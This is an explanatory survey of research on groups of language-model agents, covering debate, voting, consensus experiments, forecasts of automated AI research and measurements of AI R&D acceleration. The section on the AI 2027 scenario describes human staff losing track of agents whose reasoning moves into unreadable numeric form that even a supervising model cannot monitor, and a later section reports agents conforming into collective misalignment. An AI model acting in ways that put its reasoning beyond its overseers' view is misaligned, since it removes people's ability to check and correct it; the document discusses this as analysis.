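In a debate, the agents first answer separately. A program then shows each agent the others' answers and reasoning and asks for an updated answer, sometimes for several rounds. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. On sums with six numbers, a single agent was right 67% of the time, a vote 69% and a debate 82%. On school arithmetic the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but with only 100 problems,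 the gap between voting and debate may be due to chance.

Debate can find answers that voting cannot. In one problem from the study, the agents had to work out how long Carla would take to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When the download is 40% complete, a forced restart takes 20 minutes, and she then has to download the file from the beginning. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT changed its own to the correct 160. A vote on the first-round answers could not have chosen 160, because neither agent had proposed it.

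But a persuasive mistake can spread the same way a correction does. Du and colleagues found the agents rather agreeable, and instructions that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. When a debate settled on a wrong answer, the agents confidently affirmed it. Debate did especially badly in Li and colleagues' programming tests, where GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 67% of the problems alone and 18% after a debate. The researchers attributed the drop to material from other agents' answers disrupting the code's logic.

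Later work suggests that much of the benefit comes from taking a vote among several answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting on seven tests, using groups of five agents. The small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 76.9% with a vote, 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five.

They explain this with a mathematical model in which an agent keeps a tally of support for each answer and adds one for every answer it reads. If five agents each lean 60% towards the right answer, they will on average give three right answers and two wrong ones, so the average lean stays at 60% after they read them. The model assumes that agents count answers without weighing the arguments. Carla's download shows that agents sometimes do weigh the arguments, and Choi and colleagues got better results from debate when they gave correct answers more influence than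 wrong ones.

### Assigned roles

MetaGPT and AutoGen, two early software frameworks from 2023, let agents take different roles and divide the work instead of repeating it. In a typical team of agents that writes software, one turns a request into a specification, another writes the program, and others review and test it. Each agent passes on finished work, such as a document or a file of code, and the next may see little of the reasoning behind it.

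If the first agent misunderstands the request, the rest may build and test the wrong program without making another mistake. The tester can also miss the programmer's errors, since both are often the same model with different instructions. Du and colleagues tested roles in debates between agents by telling them to answer as a professor, a doctor or a mathematician. Accuracy on exam questions rose from 71% to 74%, but with only 100 questions, a difference that small could be due to chance.

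*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) describes the largest such system of the period, MacNet. An "actor" at each point in the network produces or revises a piece of work, such as a program or a short text, and a "critic" on each link tells the actors what to improve. The agents pass on only the revised work. If they also passed on the conversations that led to it, the amount of text reaching the last agent would grow with the square of the number of actors.

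The researchers tested networks of up to 64 actors, all running on GPT-3.5. In the densest layout, every actor is linked to every other and each link has a critic, so 64 actors need 2,016 critics, which explains the description "over a thousand agents". Average quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and in most layouts levelled off at about 100 agents. Majority voting stopped helping at about eight. Irregular networks, with randomly placed links, did better than regular ones.

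These results support moderately large groups more than very large ones, and even that support depends on the task. With about four actors, most layouts beat a single agent on average quality, but on short programming problems all six layouts did worse, solving 37% to 55% compared with 61% for the single agent. Longer work also tended to score higher on some of the measures, and going from 1 to 16 actors made the work about 7.5 times as long. Actors followed 93% of the critics' suggestions, so a mistaken criticism probably had a good chance of introducing an error into correct work.

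### An orchestrator with subordinate agents

An orchestrator divides up a task and sends instructions to subordinate agents, which return their results to it, often without seeing any of one another's work.

Dividing a problem well can make a model more accurate. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to say which of 32 intervals contained the result of a calculation. Its accuracy rose from 21% to 31% when it first chose among eight wider intervals and then narrowed down its choice. The researchers knew how to split this problem, but an orchestrator has to work out the division itself. If its instructions leave out something important, a subordinate may have no way to notice.

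Combining the results is a second source of error. Choi and colleagues tested a form of debate in which a central agent merged the others' answers in each round. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 65.5% after two rounds, worse than one agent working alone. Reversing some of MacNet's networks, so that many pieces of work flowed into a few agents instead of spreading out from them, also lowered quality, in some layouts by a lot. The central agent can also receive more text than it can handle. This often happened in AgentVerse, an earlier system that assembles teams of expert agents, once it grew beyond about thirty agents.

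### A thousand agents choosing between two letters

In all these arrangements, people decide beforehand how the group will reach its answer. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia asked in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) whether agents would agree without a leader, an instruction to agree or a reason to prefer one option.

Each agent in a group held one of two letters, "k" or "z", and the group was evenly split at the start. At each step a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with their letters, and asked it which letter to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers used letters instead of "yes" and "no" because the models had a strong bias toward "yes", and they swapped the two letters at random during each run to cancel any smaller bias toward one letter.

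The tests covered ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. In groups of 50 agents, each taking about ten turns, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

Nearly all the models followed the same curve. Let m be the first letter's lead as a share of the group, so that m is 0.2 if 30 agents out of 50 hold it and 20 hold the other. The probability that an agent picks the first letter is then roughly

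P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent picks at random. If β is 1, an agent that sees a 30 to 20 split picks the more popular letter about 60% of the time, which matches the letter's current share, so its lead does not tend to grow. If β is 3, the agent picks it 77% of the time and the lead grows quickly. Physicists use the same curve to describe how atoms in a magnet line up.

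A growing lead doesn't guarantee full agreement, because in a large group someone will nearly always pick the other letter. For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models β fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a critical group size above which agreement became very unlikely. A group of 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B split repeatedly until the subgroups were small enough to stay together.

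The three researchers published this work in *Science Advances* in August 2026, under the slightly different title *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports limits from the published version that match those in the preprint: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000, possibly more, for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. The evidence is thinnest for the largest groups, because in the preprint GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach agreement at 1,000 agents comes from a single run, and the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from its majority force.

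More capable models generally had higher limits, but counting ability did not explain the difference. When the researchers asked for the most common letter in nearly balanced lists of 501, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. The weaker model could usually identify the most common letter but did not tend to choose it. The researchers suggest that the limit grows exponentially with a model's score on a general knowledge test, but they tested too few models to establish the shape of that relationship.

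They compared these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 stable relationships. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release from the University of Konstanz, concludes that language models are "significantly more effective at reaching a shared solution" than people. The experiment does not support this. Dunbar's number concerns how many people someone can know, whereas the agents read a complete list of votes and did not have to know anyone. Nobody gave the same list to 1,000 people to see whether they would agree.

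Agreement is much harder when agents have to pass messages through a network. *AgentsNet* (2025) tested groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents under this condition on five coordination tasks, including reaching a consensus. With 100 agents, the success rate was close to zero on all five.

### Why agreement is not intelligence

A few lines of code that count the letters and pick the more common one would reach agreement in a group of any size, and faster than any of the models. De Marzo, quoted in Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, similarly called majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". Majority-following involves no division of work and no reasoning about what the other agents intend.

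When a question has a right answer, following the majority can make a group less reliable. Condorcet's 101 voters do so well because each adds separate evidence. If they all copied the first voter, they would be right only 60% of the time. In a follow-up study that Dolan describes, models working alone made no mistakes on simple visual tasks, such as comparing the lengths of lines. They began to give wrong answers when told that a group had chosen those answers, especially a group of "scientists" or "judges". Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) found the same weakness in more recent models in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They asked a model the same question many times, with and without an invented consensus, and its answers shifted towards the group's.

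A group can settle on a view that its members would not otherwise choose. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the two letters with opposing opinions. Groups of 50 copies of the model Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always settled on the first, but when about 45 of the copies started with the second, virtually every group settled on the second. The effect depends on how strong the model's own preference is. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model always settled on renewable energy, whatever the starting split.

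The researchers also took a group of 50 agents and added 35 that never changed their answers. On the question about gender and sex, the group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 left. The agents had no memory, so asking them afterwards would not have revealed why they agreed. Tracing the decision would have required a record of the earlier votes.

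## 2024 and 2025: Forecasts of millions of fast AI researchers

While researchers were testing groups of a few dozen agents, or about a thousand at most, several people who worked at AI companies or had recently left them forecast groups of millions. These forecasters gave numbers and speeds as well as dates, so their forecasts are easier to compare with events than Good's or Vinge's.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the largest of these forecasts in June 2024. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that a company could set off Good's intelligence explosion by automating only AI research, a job people do almost entirely on computers. He thought AI systems could match the best researchers by the end of 2027. A leading company, which had a few hundred researchers in 2024, would have enough chips to run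 AI systems that did the work of perhaps 100 million researchers. He expected these systems to make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress (better methods of training and running models) in a year or less.

The figure of 100 million measures work in human equivalents, so the number of copies of the model could be smaller. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and calculated how many people thinking at that speed the chips could match. The company could, for instance, run 20 million copies at five times human speed or 1 million at 100 times, though very fast copies use chips less efficiently.

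Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October 2024. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of instances of a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and thinks and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He thought this might arrive as early as 2026, or much later. The speed was the least speculative part, because models could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20.

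The third forecast, *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, 2025), is a story that follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any person. They do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, but they make the company's algorithmic progress only four times as fast as it would be without AI. By September it runs 300,000 copies of a better model at about 50 times human speed, and progress is 50 times as fast as it would be without AI.

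Between March and September in the scenario, the number of copies rises by half and their speed by two thirds, giving 2.5 times as much labour. Their effect on progress grows more than twelvefold, so most of that growth must come from the quality of the models rather than their number or speed. The March model is a superb coder with mediocre judgement about what to try, while the September model is a better researcher than anyone alive.

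The forecasts also differ on what counts as human speed. Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute is a little over one word a second, but *AI 2027* puts human thinking at ten words a second. An instance that produces 100 words a second is 80 times as fast as a person by Aschenbrenner's figure, but only ten times as fast by the figure in *AI 2027*.

### How the staff of OpenBrain lose track

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how people stop being able to follow the agents. In April 2027, people need several days to double-check what the model does in one day, so an older model does much of the monitoring. By June, the researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress. When they suggest an idea, the agents often reply with a report showing that they tested it three weeks ago and it looked unpromising. By September, the staff "can barely follow along", and their role is roughly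 that of a company's board of directors. When the staff say that "Agent-4" thinks something, they mean the whole collective.

Speed explains only part of this. Early in the story, the company's models write out their reasoning in English, so a person with enough time could trace what they did. From March 2027 they instead pass long lists of numbers from one stage of thinking to the next, and each list might carry more than 1,000 times as much information as a token. People then have to ask the models to translate. By September even the older model that is supposed to supervise the newer one cannot read its reasoning, so the company could keep a complete record of that reasoning and still be unable to use it.

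When *AI 2027* was written, its team knew of no leading company that had built its best models this way. *AI 2027* adds that if agents keep reasoning in mostly honest English, people will notice bad intentions much more easily and the story should be more optimistic. People seem likely to lose the ability to keep pace in any company that automates most of its research, but whether they can still trace the agents' reasoning depends more on how the company designs its models.

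### Number, speed and Amdahl's law

Having 50,000 superb coders at 30 times human speed would make a company only four times as fast, partly because extra workers and faster workers help with different things.

Faster agents can shorten serial time, the time taken by steps that must follow one another, but extra agents cannot. If every step of a problem depends on the one before, a million instances at human speed take about as long as one, while one instance thinking ten times as fast takes a tenth of the time. The million could try many approaches to the current step or prepare for its possible results, but research steps usually have many possible results. For this kind of problem, Aschenbrenner's 1 million copies at 100 times human speed are much more useful than his 20 million at five times, although both groups do the same amount of work in a day.

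Faster thinking has its own limit, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out for computers in 1967. Suppose a project takes time T, and a share p of that time goes on work that AI can do s times as fast. The rest takes as long as before. The new time is

(1 − p) × T + p × T/s

and dividing the old time by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

S = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so S can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p). This is Amdahl's law.

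Take a ten-year project that consists of three years of thinking and seven years of experiments, so that p is 0.3.

| Change | Thinking (years) | Experiments (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times as fast | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 | 1.37 |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 0.03 | 7 | 7.03 | 1.42 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Instant thinking and half the time on experiments | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.86 |

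Even instant thinking makes the project only 1.43 times as fast. Going from 10 to 100 times human speed saves about three months, while halving the experiments saves three and a half years. Once thinking is fast, the project's length depends almost entirely on how many experiments it needs and how long they take.

Amdahl's law applies to stages that must all be finished, but some kinds of progress add together. *AI 2027* attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. In June 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast as normal while its computing power grows at the usual rate, so total progress is about five times as fast (half of ten plus half of one). If the two halves were stages of one project, the same tenfold improvement would make the project only 1.8 times as fast. Two forecasters could agree about what the agents can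 do and still disagree widely about the result if one treats the slow part as a stage that must be finished and the other treats it as a separate contribution to the total.

AI research is limited mostly by computing power, because researchers test their ideas by training models, and adding researchers does not add chips. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important obstacle and does not claim that a million times the labour would give a million times the speed. He estimates a tenfold speed-up, which he thinks is conservative. Automated researchers could spend the equivalent of months checking an experiment for bugs before running it, and colleagues told him that avoiding buggy runs would save between two thirds and nine tenths of the computing on most projects. Automated researchers could also test more ideas on small models, and might learn to predict which experiments will fail, as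 senior researchers already do. Any gain in efficiency would free chips for more experiments.

He also reports an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who asks why the tens of thousands of academics working on machine learning contribute so little to the leading companies' advances if extra researchers speed up progress so much. Academics have few chips, which fits the view that computing power limits progress. But they also cannot see the companies' code or unpublished results, and automated researchers inside a company could see both. The example is a good reason to doubt that labour alone would be enough, but it is weak evidence about labour with access to the largest datacenters.

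### How the forecasts stood at the end of 2026

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in its models appearing capable. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a regular test of how much a model can speed up a small training program, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

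In a more open-ended test, several agents shared their findings as they worked on a problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

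Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen a bad next step, and had the models suggest a better one. Another Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion higher only about 20% of the time. The June report therefore describes people as still having an advantage in research judgement.

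Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies track how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and what they use their computing power for. In September the company published an estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

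That is a very fast rise, but Anthropic's own models rated who led each piece of work, and people still supervised the work Claude led. The figure also measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work got done. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with research that people lead.

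In November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to AP's summary (2026). METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The evaluators had unusually good access, but much of what they saw could be interpreted in several ways, and outsiders cannot check their reasoning.

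In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and about twice as fast by the end of the year. This forecast has done well so far, though it is only loosely comparable to METR's headline figure, which compares Anthropic with itself a year earlier, while the scenario compares a company with and without AI.

The scenario's next step looks harder to reach on time. It relies on models completing coding tasks that would take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027. Anthropic cites METR's measurements, in which models completed 12-hour tasks about half the time in early 2026 and the task length doubled roughly every four months. If that rate held steady, models would manage tasks of about 100 hours in early 2027, but wouldn't manage tasks of a full working year, about 2,000 hours, until the second half of 2028. The scenario assumed that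 the doubling would keep speeding up.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors always treated 2027 as uncertain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. In July 2025 the team pushed back its median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half.

Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers by the end of 2027, which has not yet passed, and a tenfold acceleration by 2028. He also warned that if a company automates 70% of research, the other 30% will soon hold it back. Anthropic had a mild form of this problem in 2026, when its models began to write code faster than people could review it.

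In January 2026, Amodei repeated his definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describing millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought they might arrive within one to two years. The definition includes proving unsolved theorems, which AI systems did repeatedly in 2026, in one case with about 10,000 agents. But Claude led only a quarter of Anthropic's research in August, and a country of geniuses in the company's datacenters would presumably have led far more.

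Estimates differ on how much faster the work must get before progress doubles. Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and their median answer was that the newest model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this estimate is far too high, and guesses that making the staff's work about five times as fast would be enough.

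Under Amdahl's law, a small difference in the share of research time taken up by people's work could produce this disagreement. If the share is 62.5%, speeding up that work fivefold doubles progress. If it is 51.3%, doubling progress requires about a fortyfold speed-up. Nobody outside the companies can measure the share that precisely, and perhaps nobody inside them can either.

### Limits outside the datacenter

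AI research is a favourable case for these forecasts because its experiments run on computers. Amodei is mainly interested in medicine and other sciences, and his essay lists what would slow down a "country of geniuses". Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing. For example, particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and an AI system with good values would not simply override them. Physical laws limit how fast signals travel and how densely engineers can pack computation.

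Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could compress 100 years into one, because too many experiments and pieces of equipment would have to work the first time.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more doubtful in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they think the main delay comes after invention. People have to turn a capable model into products, learn where the products fail, and reorganise their work around them. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because replacing the steam engine achieved little until owners learned, by trial and error, how to rebuild the factory around electric power.

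Narayanan and Kapoor also think safety concerns slow adoption for good reason. One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program missed most cases when independent researchers tested it in a hospital. A developer can release a better version overnight, but doctors still need to check whether it works on their patients. Amodei also counts human institutions as one of several obstacles, but he expects AI to help reform them, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to set the pace of adoption.

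Amodei replies that intelligence "routes around" such obstacles over time. A better method might let scientists learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, and simulation might replace some experiments. Clinical trials take so long partly because many drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any effect. Regulators can approve a very effective treatment much sooner. For example, they authorised the first covid vaccines within a year of the start of the pandemic. He therefore expects better minds to shorten work like the ten-year project's seven years of experiments, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed.

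He thinks many past discoveries came late because researchers lacked the idea. Biologists first saw CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. A cleverer researcher might have seen this sooner. But biologists recognised what CRISPR does for bacteria only after they had read the DNA of many bacteria and viruses and could compare them, and they then needed years of laboratory work to learn how it cuts DNA. A country of geniuses in 1990 would have had to collect much of that data first.

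Adoption speed varies between fields. Anthropic's engineers handed most of their coding to Claude in little more than a year, far faster than factory owners adopted electric motors. They could test the code at once and undo mistakes, and they did not need a regulator's permission. Hospitals have none of these advantages. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Doctors can shorten the wait if they find an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts the later effect. But they can know the sign is reliable only if someone has already followed patients long enough to see that effect.

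## 2025 and 2026: Experiments on whether more agents do better

The forecasts of 2024 and 2025 treated each extra copy of a model as extra labour. Researchers have tested this idea mostly with 30 agents or fewer. Some teams of agents scored nearly twice as high as a single agent, while others scored less than a third as high. The kind of task explains much of the difference, and the number of tokens the team and the single agent could each use explains much of the rest.

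### One budget, five arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks in which an agent has to act, look at the result and act again. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: independent agents whose answers a program combined without comparing them, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debated with one another, and a hybrid with an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents. One model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total budget, about 4,800 tokens per attempt on average, which the agents in a team had to share.

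| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

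The best financial result was a relative gain of 80.8%, and the worst Minecraft result was a relative loss of 70.0%. Debating agents did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks (66.4%) and on the web (34.7%). Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the tests and all four kinds of team, but the results varied so much that this average means little.

Financial questions are easy to split among agents. One agent can read a company's filings while another looks for news about regulation and a third estimates the effect on the business, and none of them needs to know what the others are reading. Crafting tasks in Minecraft can't be split this way. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into the crafting grid and makes the wall. The team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe,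 another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for the task.

Checking also limited errors. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents, whose work nobody checked, and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. The orchestrator was especially good at catching omissions. In 16% to 25% of cases, single agents left out a fact they had already established, compared with about 8% for teams with an orchestrator.

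The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of how much extra work the failures caused, based on records of the agents' work. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, so the 17.2 does not mean that independent agents got 17 times as many answers wrong. After the researchers controlled for other factors, such as the effort spent on coordination, their error estimate had no detectable effect on a team's score.

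They also built a statistical model to predict scores from the AI model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Its fit was modest, accounting for about 37% of the variation in results not used to build it, or 41% with a better measure of ability. It was more useful for ranking arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of the combinations the researchers had held back, compared with 20% for guessing.

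One rule they draw from it is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set in the software and command-line tests, but the wider statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. When the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks, the clearest remaining result was the unsurprising one that tasks with high single-agent scores also have high scores overall. The term for the 45% rule did not hold up under that test.

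Larger teams also use more of their token budget talking. A single agent took about 7 turns per attempt, and a team with an orchestrator took about 28. Extending the trend, Kim and colleagues predict about 157 turns for ten agents, which would leave around 30 tokens, or 23 words, for each turn. They conclude that teams of more than three or four agents run short of tokens for reasoning. That is a good reason not to split a small budget among many agents, but it is much weaker evidence about a group with a thousand times as many tokens.

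### How many independent agents a group is worth

Even with unlimited tokens, agents that answer the same question often make the same mistakes. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) estimate how much these shared mistakes reduce the value of a large group. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pull a rope less hard in a group than alone.

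Give each agent a score of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose every score has the same variance, σ², and every pair of scores has the same correlation, ρ. The correlation is 0 if the agents' errors are unrelated, and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. The average of N such scores then has the variance

σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ÷ N

The average of M independent scores has the variance σ² ÷ M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective team size:

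N_eff = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If the correlation ρ is 0, as Condorcet's theorem assumes, N agents are worth N independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent ones and a thousand are worth just under two. For any fixed ρ above 0, the effective team size cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. Survey researchers have used the same formula since the 1960s, because they learn less from interviewing ten neighbours than from interviewing ten strangers.

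The correlation may change as a group grows, so Bertalanič and Fortuna let it depend on N:

ρ = c × N^(−β)

Here c sets the general level of correlation and β sets how quickly it falls as agents join. If β is 0, the correlation never falls and the effective team size cannot exceed 1 ÷ c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective team size keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

When copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B debated hard arithmetic problems, the best fit was c = 0.57 with β very close to 0. Taking β as exactly 0, 10,000 such agents would be worth

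10,000 ÷ (1 + 9,999 × 0.57) ≈ 1.8

independent agents. Copies that never read one another's answers did better, with c around 0.4 and β around 0.25. Since 10,000^0.25 is 10, their correlation would be 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.04, and 10,000 of them would be worth

10,000 ÷ (1 + 9,999 × 0.04) ≈ 25

To get from 25 to 50, the group would need 160,000 agents, 16 times as many.

Both figures are extrapolations from experiments that used mainly small models and at most 30 agents. When the researchers fitted the formula to groups of two, three and five agents, it predicted the results for groups of up to 30 well, with an average error of 5% to 12%. But 10,000 agents is more than 300 times the largest group they tested. Naam's argument about a million agents extrapolates even further, also from experiments on small groups.

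The figure of 25 is also generous, because it is based on how varied the agents' answers were, and a new wrong answer adds as much variety as a new right one. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured which agents were right, every group reached a firm limit, whether or not its members had read one another's answers.

However, a low effective team size is not always a bad sign, because agents that all know the answer will agree. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, got 87% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions right on its own, and five copies that debated gave answers as varied as those of 1.02 independent agents. The formula also doesn't cover agents that answer different questions, such as ten agents that each read a different company's accounts.

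Mixing model families, with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents, lowered c on the arithmetic problems from 0.57 to 0.35 and so raised the ceiling from about 1.8 to 2.9. That is a large relative improvement, but 30 agents are still equivalent to fewer than three. Variety can also reduce quality. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while those that debated scored 2 points above.

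Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested what agents gain from reading one another by having some debate and others only reread their own earlier answers. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems started at about 10% and rose by 16 points with debate and 18 with rereading. In a third, placebo condition, agents read answers to unrelated questions, and their effective team size was almost the same as with rereading. For copies of one small model, the benefit of debate seems to come from having a second try. Debate used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens for each effective agent.

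### One agent with the whole budget

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team, giving each the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. This is much like the test that Fan and colleagues proposed as a standard, which compares a team with one agent that has the team's entire budget. The questions required a chain of facts, such as where the director of a novel's film adaptation was born.

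With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of the questions correctly, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, and the best kind of team answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 42.3%. These scores give collaboration gains of 0.93 and 0.99. Teams were clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, too few for either the single agent or the teams to reason usefully. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because at the larger budgets the single agent and the best teams scored nearly the same, though the single agent was simpler to run and used fewer of its available tokens.

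Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let C be everything the single agent can read and M a message that another agent writes after reading C. M cannot contain more information about the right answer than C does, because anyone who has C could write M. If an agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, replacing the full text with messages can lose information but cannot add any.

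The condition is demanding because the theorem is about the amount of information, not the work of extracting it. The number 8,633 completely determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so a message that contains them adds no information, but it saves the reader the trouble of finding them. A team can also help if a single agent copes badly with what it reads, as Tran and Kiela confirmed by damaging the text. The single agent stayed ahead of a team whose members worked in sequence when 30% of the text was replaced with random words, but the team was clearly better at 70%, perhaps because handing over a summary at each step filtered out some of the nonsense. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

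The single agent and the team succeeded on partly different questions. Of the 1,175 questions that the model Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted, both answered 265 correctly, only the single agent answered another 124, and only the team answered another 72. The team looked into about twice as many people, places and other leads, which sometimes turned up the answer but more often led it off course. A judge that chose the right answer whenever either side had it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent and 29% for the team. The tests involved only text, without web search or other tools, and teams probably have the most to gain on tasks that use such tools.

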